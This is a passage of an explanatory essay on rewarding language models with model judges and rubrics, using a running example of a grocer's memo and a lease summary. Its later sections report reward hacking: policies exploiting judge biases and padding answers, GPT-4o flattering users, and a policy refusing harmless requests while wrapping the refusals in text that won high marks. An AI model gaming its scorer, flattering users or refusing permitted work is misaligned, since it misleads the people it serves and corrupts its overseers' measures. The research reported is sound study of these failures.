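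They then used the new criteria to train a 27-billion-parameter model. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work in September 2026 with the words "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". The human evidence for this claim is 38 comparisons. In blind tests on sections of their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2, and on story continuations they preferred it by 19 to 1.

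Margins that wide are very unlikely to be luck, so these readers did find the trained model better. But all of them had worked on the method, and they compared its writing with the untrained model's, not with the expert originals. The judge also didn't prevent the average sentence in the stories from growing from 13 words before training to 27 after. The human originals averaged 17.

### Ranking very good work

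The good agreement rates and Meta's results are compatible, because an average mixes easy comparisons with hard ones. Suppose one memo is clearly better in four fifths of comparisons, and a judge agrees with experts on 72 per cent of these. In the remaining fifth, both memos are good, and the judge agrees with experts on only 42 per cent. Its overall agreement is 66 per cent, the same as GDPval's grader. This judge is useful early in training, when the policy's attempts vary a lot in quality. Later, when nearly every attempt is good, it agrees with experts less often than chance and pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

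These numbers are invented, and GDPval's grader may do much better than this on good work. But its overall rate is also consistent with results this poor, and late in training the developer mostly needs to know how the judge ranks good work.

Even an unbiased judge becomes less useful as the attempts get more alike, and so does a human grader. Nagl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the judge and human graders. If the human grades are correct and the judge's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.36 when the quality of the solutions varies only a third as much. More comparisons can make up for this loss, but they can't correct a judge that tends to prefer worse solutions.

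Nagl and colleagues also tested whether a judge could replace a human reviewer, which requires its grades to be about as close to the other reviewers' grades as a human's would be. Two judges from different companies met this standard on solutions written by people, but the result did not extend to solutions written by models. This matters for training, where a model writes every attempt. However, only 15 of the 45 solutions came from models alone, so few that a fairly good judge could fail the test by chance. Those 15 came from both weak and strong systems, so the difficulty may lie in the way models write rather than in the quality of their solutions.

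Rao and Callison-Burch compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges of three AI research assistants, which search the literature and write reports. Each judge marked 931 criteria for every assistant. Both ranked Google's assistant first, OpenAI's second and xAI's third, but Google's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant with Sonnet as judge (p = 0.003) and not with Gemini (p = 0.219).

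The two judges agreed least on the strongest system, with a kappa of 0.398, and most on the weakest, with a kappa of 0.654. Part of this difference arises because the strongest system met more criteria, so the judges would agree more often by chance, and kappa corrects for that. The average scores each judge awarded imply raw agreement of roughly 77 per cent for the strongest system and 83 per cent for the weakest. The judges did disagree more about the strongest system, but the difference was much smaller than the kappas suggest.

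The judges also disagreed more often on criteria that involved critical analysis (27.9 per cent) than on those about listing items or going into depth (14 to 15 per cent). No human experts took part, so the study can't show which judge was right. But training a policy on one judge would reward somewhat different analysis from training it on the other, and the grocer's memo depends mostly on analysis.

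### Whether better models make better judges

One reply is that these are faults of today's models, and that each new generation of language models should grade better than the last. A judge also only has to recognise a better memo than the policy's, not write one.

There is good evidence that judges are getting better at marking ordinary work. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 1,240 student answers to chemistry questions, which teaching assistants had marked against 27 criteria. The model matched the human marks 78.0 per cent of the time, and 80.7 per cent when given five marked answers as examples. In an earlier study of the same data, GPT-4 matched them 70.9 per cent of the time. The two studies used different prompts, so the newer model may not account for all of the improvement. Because the answers were written by students and averaged about 120 words, the improvement also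 shows little about how well judges can rank excellent memos.

Li and colleagues used the improved criteria to compare four judges on stories and Wikipedia articles. The weakest, Qwen3.5-27B, still scored the machine's writing above the human originals, while the three stronger judges scored the originals higher. They also suspect that a weak judge held back their training on Wikipedia articles, where the policy's score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, with human writing set at 10.

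So stronger models apply good criteria better, but they don't necessarily come up with those criteria themselves. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 were much stronger than Qwen3.5-27B, yet without the improved criteria they still favoured the machine-written sections. If that was a mistake, a set of examples that someone had already labelled as good corrected it after greater general ability had failed to.

Judges also have to improve as the models they grade improve. A company can train a small policy with a large judge, as Meta did, but it has no stronger judge for its own best model. The next generation of judges may be better at telling good memos apart, but the policies they grade will probably also write memos that are harder to tell apart. Finding out whether judges are getting better or worse at grading the newest policies would require experts to grade the best work of each generation.

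Human grades can matter more than a newer model. The most accurate grader in the chemistry study, ahead of GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Flash, was a version of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. Researchers had trained it on the teaching assistants' marks, and it matched them 86.8 per cent of the time. Su and colleagues also trained a small judge, with 7 billion parameters, but used 160,000 verdicts from a model ten times its size instead of new human grades. Policies trained with the small judge did about as well as those trained with the large one. The large model's verdicts were easy to learn because each came with an expert's reference answer. To train a judge for the grocer's memo, someone would first have to decide which verdicts it should learn.

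## Rubrics: turning judgement into a checklist

An expert can make many of those judgements in advance by writing a rubric with a weight for each criterion. The judge then marks each criterion separately instead of rating the text as a whole. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, traces the idea to educational measurement.

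The score is

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights

Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for summaries of the grocer's warehouse lease. Four criteria add points, one subtracts points, and the positive weights total 14.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | Draft D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the tenant's right to terminate | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
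| Gives the correct notice period | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names the governing law | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A non-lawyer can read it | 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invents a clause | −6 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Score | | 11/14 | 8/14 | 14/14 | 14/14 |

Draft A is accurate but copies the lease's legal language. Draft B reads well and covers everything, but it describes a right to renew that the lease doesn't contain, so it scores (14 − 6) ÷ 14.

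Draft C is nine pages long. It states the right to terminate in three places, explains what a governing law is, spends a page on parking spaces, and never mentions that the tenant may not store alcohol in the warehouse. It gets full marks because every sentence is plain and true. Draft D covers the same points in two pages and opens with the ban on alcohol, but it gets the same score, so training treats the two drafts as equally good.

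The lawyer can add criteria for length and the ban, but only after thinking of them. Until then, training will favour padded drafts over accurate ones written in jargon.

The lawyer also makes trade-offs by setting the weights. A draft that only states the right to terminate, in plain language, scores 8/14, the same as draft B. Before seeing either draft, the lawyer has to decide whether two omissions are as bad as one invention.

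Some researchers divide by the sum of all the weights instead. With a weight of −6, that sum would be 8, and a perfect draft would score 1.75. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, avoids this by wording negative criteria positively. "Invents no clause" would then be worth 6 of the 20 points, so draft A would score 17/20 and draft B 14/20. GRPO produces the same advantages either way, because the gaps between drafts stay in the same proportion.

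### Who writes the criteria

Experts are the obvious people to write rubrics, but their time is expensive. The Chinese legal rubrics described earlier cost about $177 a question, including a reference answer. Krumdick and colleagues spent about 27.5 hours designing each of their five types of finance task, in which time an expert could grade eleven finished spreadsheets.

Rubrics can save money because an expert writes one per task instead of grading every output. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, describes training a policy that made eight attempts at each question and went through the questions up to five times, for up to 40 attempts per rubric. At 40 attempts per rubric, 100,000 attempts need 2,500 rubrics. If each rubric takes an expert five hours to write at $100 an hour, they cost $1.25 million in total, compared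 with $10 million for experts to spend an hour grading each attempt.

Judging adds another $180,000 if a model rereads everything for each of 30 criteria, at 6 cents a time. But later runs can reuse the rubrics, and after a hundred runs each one will have been used to grade 4,000 attempts.

Scale AI describes this change as promoting people from labelling preferences to designing the evaluation. The drawback is that the expert no longer reads the drafts. Any lawyer who read draft C would notice the padding, even if the rubric didn't cover it.

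Gunjal and colleagues found that a generic rubric, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question, although using one rubric for every task could save a developer more. *RubricRAG* (2026) also found that human-written rubrics were better at telling good responses from bad ones when they were specific to the question.

A shared rubric can work if the tasks are similar enough. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write video scripts. Its scripts averaged 72.8 out of 100 with one rubric for each type of video, and 72.0 with a separate rubric for every request. The test applied the same twelve measures to all scripts, which may have favoured the shared rubrics. Still, a law firm that summarizes hundreds of warehouse leases could probably reuse most of its criteria.

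Models can also write rubrics, at very little cost. A developer can give the model the question alone, or add a good answer to help it work out what matters. Researchers call rubrics written with such an answer expert-guided, although the answer sometimes comes from a stronger model and an expert may never read the rubric.

### What a rubric adds to a judge

In the finance benchmark, a judge's scores tracked human grades more closely when it had a detailed rubric. Krumdick and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade spreadsheets, with tools for looking up company filings and reading Excel files. They first gave it general instructions, written by someone without financial expertise, for assigning a score from 0 to 100. When they instead gave it the experts' rubric, one category at a time, its correlation with the human grades rose from 0.204 to 0.627.

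The comparison somewhat overstates the rubric's benefit, because the human graders had used the same rubric and the judge applied their criteria only when it was given it. The result is therefore better evidence that a model can apply experts' criteria than that it can recognise good work. The human grades also cover only 30 spreadsheets. Even if the judge graded all of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.627 would run from about 0.34 to 0.81.

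Rubrics seem to help small judge models most. Gunjal and colleagues took practitioner-approved answers to health questions, made a deliberately worse version of each, and had judges of different sizes score both. Rubrics helped every judge score the approved answer above the worse one, and the smallest judges improved most. Checking whether a summary names the governing law, for example, takes less ability than deciding how good the summary is.

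Across 940 criteria, Li and colleagues at Li Auto found that a judge with 7 billion parameters agreed with people only moderately (a kappa of 0.58), while judges with 30 billion or more reached 0.74 to 0.80.

### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether better scores lead to better policies. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, then tested it on 1,000 others. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 conversations about health for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. Each row of the table is a separate training run.

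| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from the question alone | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without expert input raised the score by 8 points over a bare rating. Giving the model that wrote the rubric a reference answer added almost 4 more. The physicians' rubrics did about as well as these expert-guided ones. The 1.1-point difference means little, because the policy scored 37.2 in another of the paper's experiments, with what looks like the same kind of rubric.

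This helps developers because an expert can often write a good answer faster than a good rubric. A stronger model may also make up for part of the missing guidance. The policy reached 34.2 per cent with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote from the question alone.

In the runs with rubrics, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10 instead of using the formula. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better overall than adding up the weights, which they call brittle. The judge may account for details that a fixed sum leaves out, for example by giving less credit for the notice period when the summary buries it on page seven. But then nobody can tell exactly why one draft beat another, and much of the appeal of a checklist is that people can inspect it.

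GPT-4o-mini assigned the rewards in training and also graded the test against the physicians' criteria. The trained model could therefore have raised its test score by learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly, without giving better answers. A separate experiment on science questions is less vulnerable to this problem because its test was multiple choice, with an answer key. Accuracy on that test was up to 7 per cent higher, in relative terms, than after training on ratings given without a rubric.

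*RubricHub* takes the use of models as authors much further, with rubrics for about 110,000 questions on medicine, science, writing, chat and following instructions. Models wrote the criteria in three steps:

1. A model reads the question, a sample answer and a list of principles for good rubrics, and proposes criteria.
2. A model merges the proposals of several different models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, into one rubric.
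3. A model compares two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria for what makes an answer exceptional. "Is the code correct?" might become a question about rare inputs and running time.

Li and colleagues took Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pre-trained, and trained it first to imitate high-scoring answers from stronger models, then with reinforcement learning on the rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, compared with 46.7 for the official post-trained version and 67.2 for GPT-5. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 66.2, so imitation explains little of the gain.

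The 14-billion-parameter model's lead over GPT-5 on HealthBench doesn't show that it gives better medical advice. HealthBench is itself a checklist that a model marks, and this policy had trained on tens of thousands of medical checklists. It also led GPT-5 on a second medical test, by 83.2 to 80.0, but it trailed on two writing tests and scored 58.5 to GPT-5's 85.7 on multiple-choice science questions. Training on rubrics clearly taught it a lot about writing complete answers, but less about science.

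Rubric quality mattered a lot. When Li and colleagues kept Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions but replaced the rubrics with their own, the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. The new medical rubrics average over 30 criteria, compared with about seven in the originals.

Criteria that subtract points for mistakes, however, didn't help. The RubricHub policy scored 63.2 on HealthBench with them and 66.2 without them. Li and colleagues attribute this to the grader, which is less accurate on negative criteria. A judge can check the notice period against a single clause, but to apply the −6 for an invented clause, it has to compare every statement in the summary with 90 pages of lease. Gunjal and colleagues saw no difference from such criteria, and suggest that models have trouble predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

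### When every draft passes

A rubric is useful for training only while drafts score differently on it. Tian and colleagues call a criterion saturated when every draft in a group gets full marks on it. It then adds the same amount to every score, so it has no effect on training. Once all 16 summaries of the lease state the right to terminate, the notice period and the governing law in plain language, the policy learns nothing more from the rubric, even if some summaries resemble draft C and others draft D.

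Near that point, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the judge's small errors. Suppose all 16 drafts deserve 14/14, but the judge overlooks the governing law in one and gives it 12/14. That draft gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26. The advantages would be the same if the judge had overlooked the right to terminate instead.

### Telling excellent work from good work

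Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes about the best answers do the most damage. Their argument starts from a standard result about an idealised form of reinforcement learning that rewards high scores and penalizes drift from the original model. After training,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty and so stronger training. Suppose the original model's answers have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. After training, 63 per cent of what the policy writes comes from answers that the scorer ranked in the top tenth, and less than 1 per cent comes from the bottom half. If the scorer mixed up bad answers with terrible ones, hardly anyone would notice. If it put good answers above excellent ones, most of the policy's output would suffer.

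Zhang and colleagues calculate that a scorer can misgrade most answers and still train a policy almost as well as a perfect scorer would, provided it ranks the top 10 per cent correctly. A scorer that is wrong only about the best answers seems to work while the policy stays close to the original model, but fails as training moves the policy further away.

A rubric writer therefore needs to see excellent answers, which the untrained policy rarely produces. Zhang and colleagues took these answers from stronger models. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the question, then compared two answers and turned their differences into new or sharper criteria. In the version that repeated this comparison, it used the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric each time. For a patient with serious symptoms, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the response must mention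 urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the rubrics and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also added several other strong models for diversity.

| Rubric | Health: wins | Health: benchmark score | Finance: wins | Finance: benchmark score |
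|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the question only | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% | 26.9 |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% | 26.9 |
| Refined on one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% | 28.4 |
| Refined on four diverse pairs of great answers | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% | 30.2 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the wins. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup to test how well a rubric can capture one judge's preferences. Scores also rose by 5.1 points on HealthBench and 3.3 points on the finance part of PRBench. These gains are more modest, but they are better evidence of real quality because human experts wrote the criteria for both benchmarks.

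Even the refined rubrics often failed to separate strong answers. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, the first rubrics' scores matched GPT-4.1's choice of the better answer 40.3 per cent of the time, and the best refined rubrics' scores matched it 49.2 per cent of the time. Ties counted as errors, so a rate below 50 per cent doesn't necessarily mean the rubrics did worse than a coin toss.

The method could rescue draft D. A model that compares it with draft C might notice the ban on alcohol and add a criterion for it. But this only works if at least one draft mentions the ban and the model recognises that the ban matters more to a grocer than the page on parking.

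### Replacing criteria during training

Refining a rubric before training only delays saturation, because the policy keeps improving. *RARE* therefore updates the rubric during training. For each request, the policy writes eight responses and Qwen3.7-Plus grades them. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 looks for a difference in quality that the rest of the rubric misses and writes a new criterion to replace the old one. Qwen3.7-Plus then grades the same responses on the new criterion before the policy learns from them. GPT-5.4 replaces at most three criteria at a time and keeps those that still distinguish between the responses.

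In one example, all eight scripts for a ghost story contained everything the request asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained, so it scored zero. Another explained the clues and kept full marks. Across 3,336 such changes, the new criteria distinguished between the scripts 78 per cent of the time.

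The method worked best when the replacements described a flaw in the current scripts and gave full marks for avoiding it. These replacements raised the average score by 3.8 points over fixed rubrics (75.8 versus 72.0), while replacements that described a desirable quality raised it by 2.0 points. This fits surprisingly well with the trouble that penalties caused elsewhere. Nobody had to predict the policy's mistakes, because GPT-5.4 could identify them in the scripts.

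The same model, GPT-5.4, revised the rubrics and awarded these scores, using twelve fixed measures. Tian and colleagues therefore asked five doctoral students in computer science to compare 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which was which. Each pair received three ratings, and the majority preferred the script from changing rubrics in 38 pairs and the script from fixed rubrics in 13. This is fairly strong evidence that ordinary readers notice the difference, though the students were not judging as professional screenwriters. The gain was much smaller on WritingBench, a general writing test, where changing rubrics raised the score from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10.

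Replacing a criterion is also risky. If the correct notice period is removed from the rubric because every summary includes it, later summaries can get it wrong without losing points. Tian and colleagues report that scripts still largely met the old requirements later in training. But a wrong notice period could harm the grocer far more than a weak ending harms a script, so a lawyer would want to keep that criterion permanently, even though it usually adds no training signal.

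The rubric also reflects less expertise at the end than at the beginning. A lawyer may have approved the original criteria, but a model writes the replacements, which cover the distinctions that are hardest to judge.

### Comparing drafts with each other

Developers can also avoid saturation by asking the judge which of two drafts is better. Each draft's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Drafts C and D no longer have to tie, since the judge can prefer D even if no criterion separates them.

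Comparing every pair is expensive. A group of 16 drafts contains 120 pairs, or 240 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Judging 100,000 drafts this way takes 1.5 million comparisons, which cost $135,000 at 9 cents each, compared with $9,000 for grading each draft once.

A knockout tournament needs only 15 comparisons for a group of 16 drafts. It compares the best drafts most often, which is sensible if mistakes about the best answers matter most. But one wrong verdict can eliminate an excellent draft. If the judge picks the better draft 75 per cent of the time, the best draft has only a 32 per cent chance of winning all four rounds.

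Another option is to compare every draft with the same reference text, as GDPval does with a professional's work. This takes 16 comparisons, one per draft, or 32 if each pair is judged in both orders. Once every draft beats the reference, the rewards are all equal again and the developer needs a better reference.

A rubric would give two equally good drafts the same score, but a judge that must choose between them will pick a winner, and the policy will be trained as if that choice reflected a real difference in quality. Tian and colleagues used comparisons to test their finished policies, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 as judges. Both favoured the policy trained on changing rubrics, though under 20 per cent of their preferences changed when the two scripts swapped places. That share could be higher in training, because drafts from a single policy are likely to be closer in quality than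 scripts from two different ones.

A developer can combine the two methods by using the rubric to reject any summary with a wrong notice period or an invented clause, then running a tournament among the rest. The judge no longer has to weigh a serious error against pleasant prose. It still has to decide which of two accurate summaries is more useful to this tenant, and it can't do that well without being told that he sells wine.

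## What happens when a model is trained hard against an imperfect scorer

Model judges, rubrics and tournaments all score work with some error, and how much damage that error does depends on how hard the developer trains. A model trained against a flawed scorer can improve for hundreds of steps and then get worse while its scores keep rising. Researchers call that later stage over-optimisation. They call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward in ways that don't improve the work, or that make it worse.

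### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise here is random error, and bias is error that goes with some feature of the text that a policy can learn to produce.

Suppose the judge of the grocer's memo adds 4 points for each market report the memo cites. The first few reports also raise the memo's true quality by supplying facts the grocer needs, but later ones lower it by burying the advice. Say a memo citing x reports has a true quality of 50 + 6x − 0.5x².

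| Reports cited | True quality | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 63.5 | 12 | 75.5 |
| 6 | 68 | 24 | 92 |
| 8 | 66 | 32 | 98 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The first report the policy cites adds 5.5 points of quality and 4 of bias, so the policy deserves most of the reward for it. The sixth adds only half a point of quality and still 4 of bias. From the seventh on, each report makes the memo worse, but the score keeps rising through the tenth. Training for high scores increasingly rewards bias because each additional report does less for quality but adds the same amount of bias. If each report added 7 points of bias instead of 4, the policy would end up citing 13 reports, and its memos would have a quality of 43.5, lower than if it cited none.

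Ordinary noise doesn't have this effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what happens if quality and noise both follow a normal distribution and are unrelated to each other. On average,

quality above the mean = score above the mean × quality variance ÷ (quality variance + noise variance)

If quality has a standard deviation of 15 points and noise has one of 10, a memo that scores 20 points above the mean is, on average, about 14 points better than the mean. The score overstates the memo's advantage, but higher scores still go with better memos. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality eventually fell as scores rose, so this kind of noise cannot alone explain their results.

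Wang and colleagues tested whether a bias is enough to start the process by deliberately adding one. One judge graded answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B, and a second gave a bonus to any answer with a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They tried four features on two datasets. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to collect the bonus while the first judge's score stalled or fell. The earliest case began at step 68 and the latest at step 478. In the other two combinations, the model never found the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

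The policy tended to find the scorer's bonus for a feature sooner when that feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. Citations in a memo are an example, since a well-researched memo has some. If a scorer were biased towards citations, the policy would easily find the bias, but people would have trouble noticing it.

On a benchmark of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. It scored 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise, and 44.4 with a bonus for certain words. So a biased scorer can make a model worse than it was before training, or only reduce how much it improves.

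### Gao and colleagues' scaling law

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality rose and then fell in models of the GPT-3 family. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the small reward models and graded the results with the large one.

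They measured how hard they had optimised a policy by how far it had moved from its starting point. Their measure, the KL divergence, is zero if the policy writes exactly as before and grows as it comes to favour text that it used to write rarely. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true gain from reinforcement learning followed the formula

gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Over-optimisation sets in sooner when β is larger. By this formula, quality returns to its starting level once d reaches about 2.7 times its value at peak quality.

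They also tried best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers without changing the policy. With this method, the gain was d × (α − β × d), which returns to zero at twice the value of d where it peaks. They chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Policies improved further before declining when the reward model was larger or was trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from the training than smaller ones, but they didn't exploit the reward model any more.

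Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the same formula fits these methods too, when GPT-4's preferences are used to measure quality. Removing the separate scorer therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because the comparisons are also limited and imperfect.

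Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much more a developer can gain by collecting more comparisons. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, they find that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and log M)

A developer with few comparisons soon reaches the point where further training can't help. Adding comparisons moves that point slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the largest possible gain by about 41 per cent. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

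If this holds for human experts, buying a thousand times as many comparisons is a poor way to get a much better policy. But the formula assumes that the developer picks the pairs in advance, without knowing which answers are good. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also disputes the square root and derives a different expression for the best possible gain. It agrees that an inaccurate scorer does more harm as training gets stronger.

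### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

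Here the bias was in people's own judgements rather than in a model's imitation of them. If the grocer's owner is eager to open stores abroad, he may well give a thumbs-up to a memo that tells him to go ahead. If the advice was wrong, he would find out only a year later, and nobody would ask him to rate the memo again.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured the same thing as the new reward.

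This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment. The update combined several changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### Misapplied and incomplete rubrics

A rubric should be harder to exploit than a thumbs-up because each criterion is specific. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with rubrics from Li Auto's RubricHub.

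In both medicine and science, one policy was trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three of the leading models of early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a reference panel and took no part in training. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The stronger judge agreed on 92 per cent in both subjects.

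Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. They counted the credit as undeserved if all three reference models rejected the claim that the answer met the criterion. With the weak judge, the undeserved share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend.

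The judges made three ordinary kinds of mistake, all about equally common. If a criterion for the lease summary required both the notice period and the penalty for leaving early, a judge might give credit for the notice period alone. It might also credit a point that the summary only implied, or accept a passage because it was on the right topic. The weak judge made roughly seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

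Training a policy against a judge that applies the rubric correctly can still make its answers worse if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the untrained model with the medical policy trained using the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it did not.

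On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. They resemble draft C of the lease summary, but with more factual errors.

This may be because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of criteria of the first kind that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Even a lawyer who can list what a summary should include cannot list every way it might mislead.

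The stronger judge reduced the overall loss of quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the panel's rubric-free rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination of subject and judge, so some of the difference could be chance, though the drop was smaller with the stronger judge in both subjects.

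### Coverage and appropriateness in medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger loss with the same collection of medical rubrics. Qwen3-4B was trained for 300 steps in three separate runs, and the results were measured in two ways. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, based on criteria written for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care when they need it.

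Training lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0 but raised coverage, the usual score, from 26.6 to 32.1, so coverage alone would have made the training look successful. Two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model, one in 66 per cent of comparisons and the other in 94 per cent.

One test prompt was "My baby has a fever". The trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral must not be buried in a long text.

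The paper attributes this to combining the criteria in a weighted sum, which lets a policy that misses the important decision earn the points back with easy extras. To check this before any training, the researchers edited 300 of the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. A developer could run the same test on the lease rubric in an afternoon by deleting the ban on alcohol from good summaries and checking whether the score changes.

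Appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but it rose by 16.0 in writing, where both judges preferred the trained policy almost every time. The researchers don't know why writing improved. The grocer's campaign may be more like those writing tasks, while the lease summary may be more like medical advice, where a single omission can outweigh everything else.

### Judges that reason

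A judge that reasons before it grades should be harder to fool than one that gives a score immediately. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. As the gold standard, they used a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, which graded answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller models to imitate its grades, some from the grades alone and others also from the reasoning that led to them.

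After this training, reasoning and non-reasoning judges looked about equally good. Agreement with the gold standard (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.88 for a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters and 0.86 for a reasoning judge with 4 billion.

Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason eventually got nearly full marks from that judge and falling marks from the gold standard. A larger judge only delayed the fall. Rubrics written by the gold-standard model didn't prevent it either, although they raised the judge's agreement to 0.90. When the judge reasoned, the gold standard's marks rose too, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

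Liu and colleagues then read the answers. One policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse harmless requests and surround each refusal with text that led the judge to give it a high mark. All 100 of the answers they examined did this. They rewrote the gold standard's instructions several times to warn against this strategy, but it still gave high marks.

The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which chose this policy's answers over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 per cent of the time on a public test of creative writing. That result placed the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, above Gemini 2.5. Training with a judge that compared answers in pairs produced another such policy.

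The agreement rates from before training did not predict any of this. They measure how a judge grades ordinary answers, which the policy no longer writes after a thousand steps.

### Whose opinion counts as true quality

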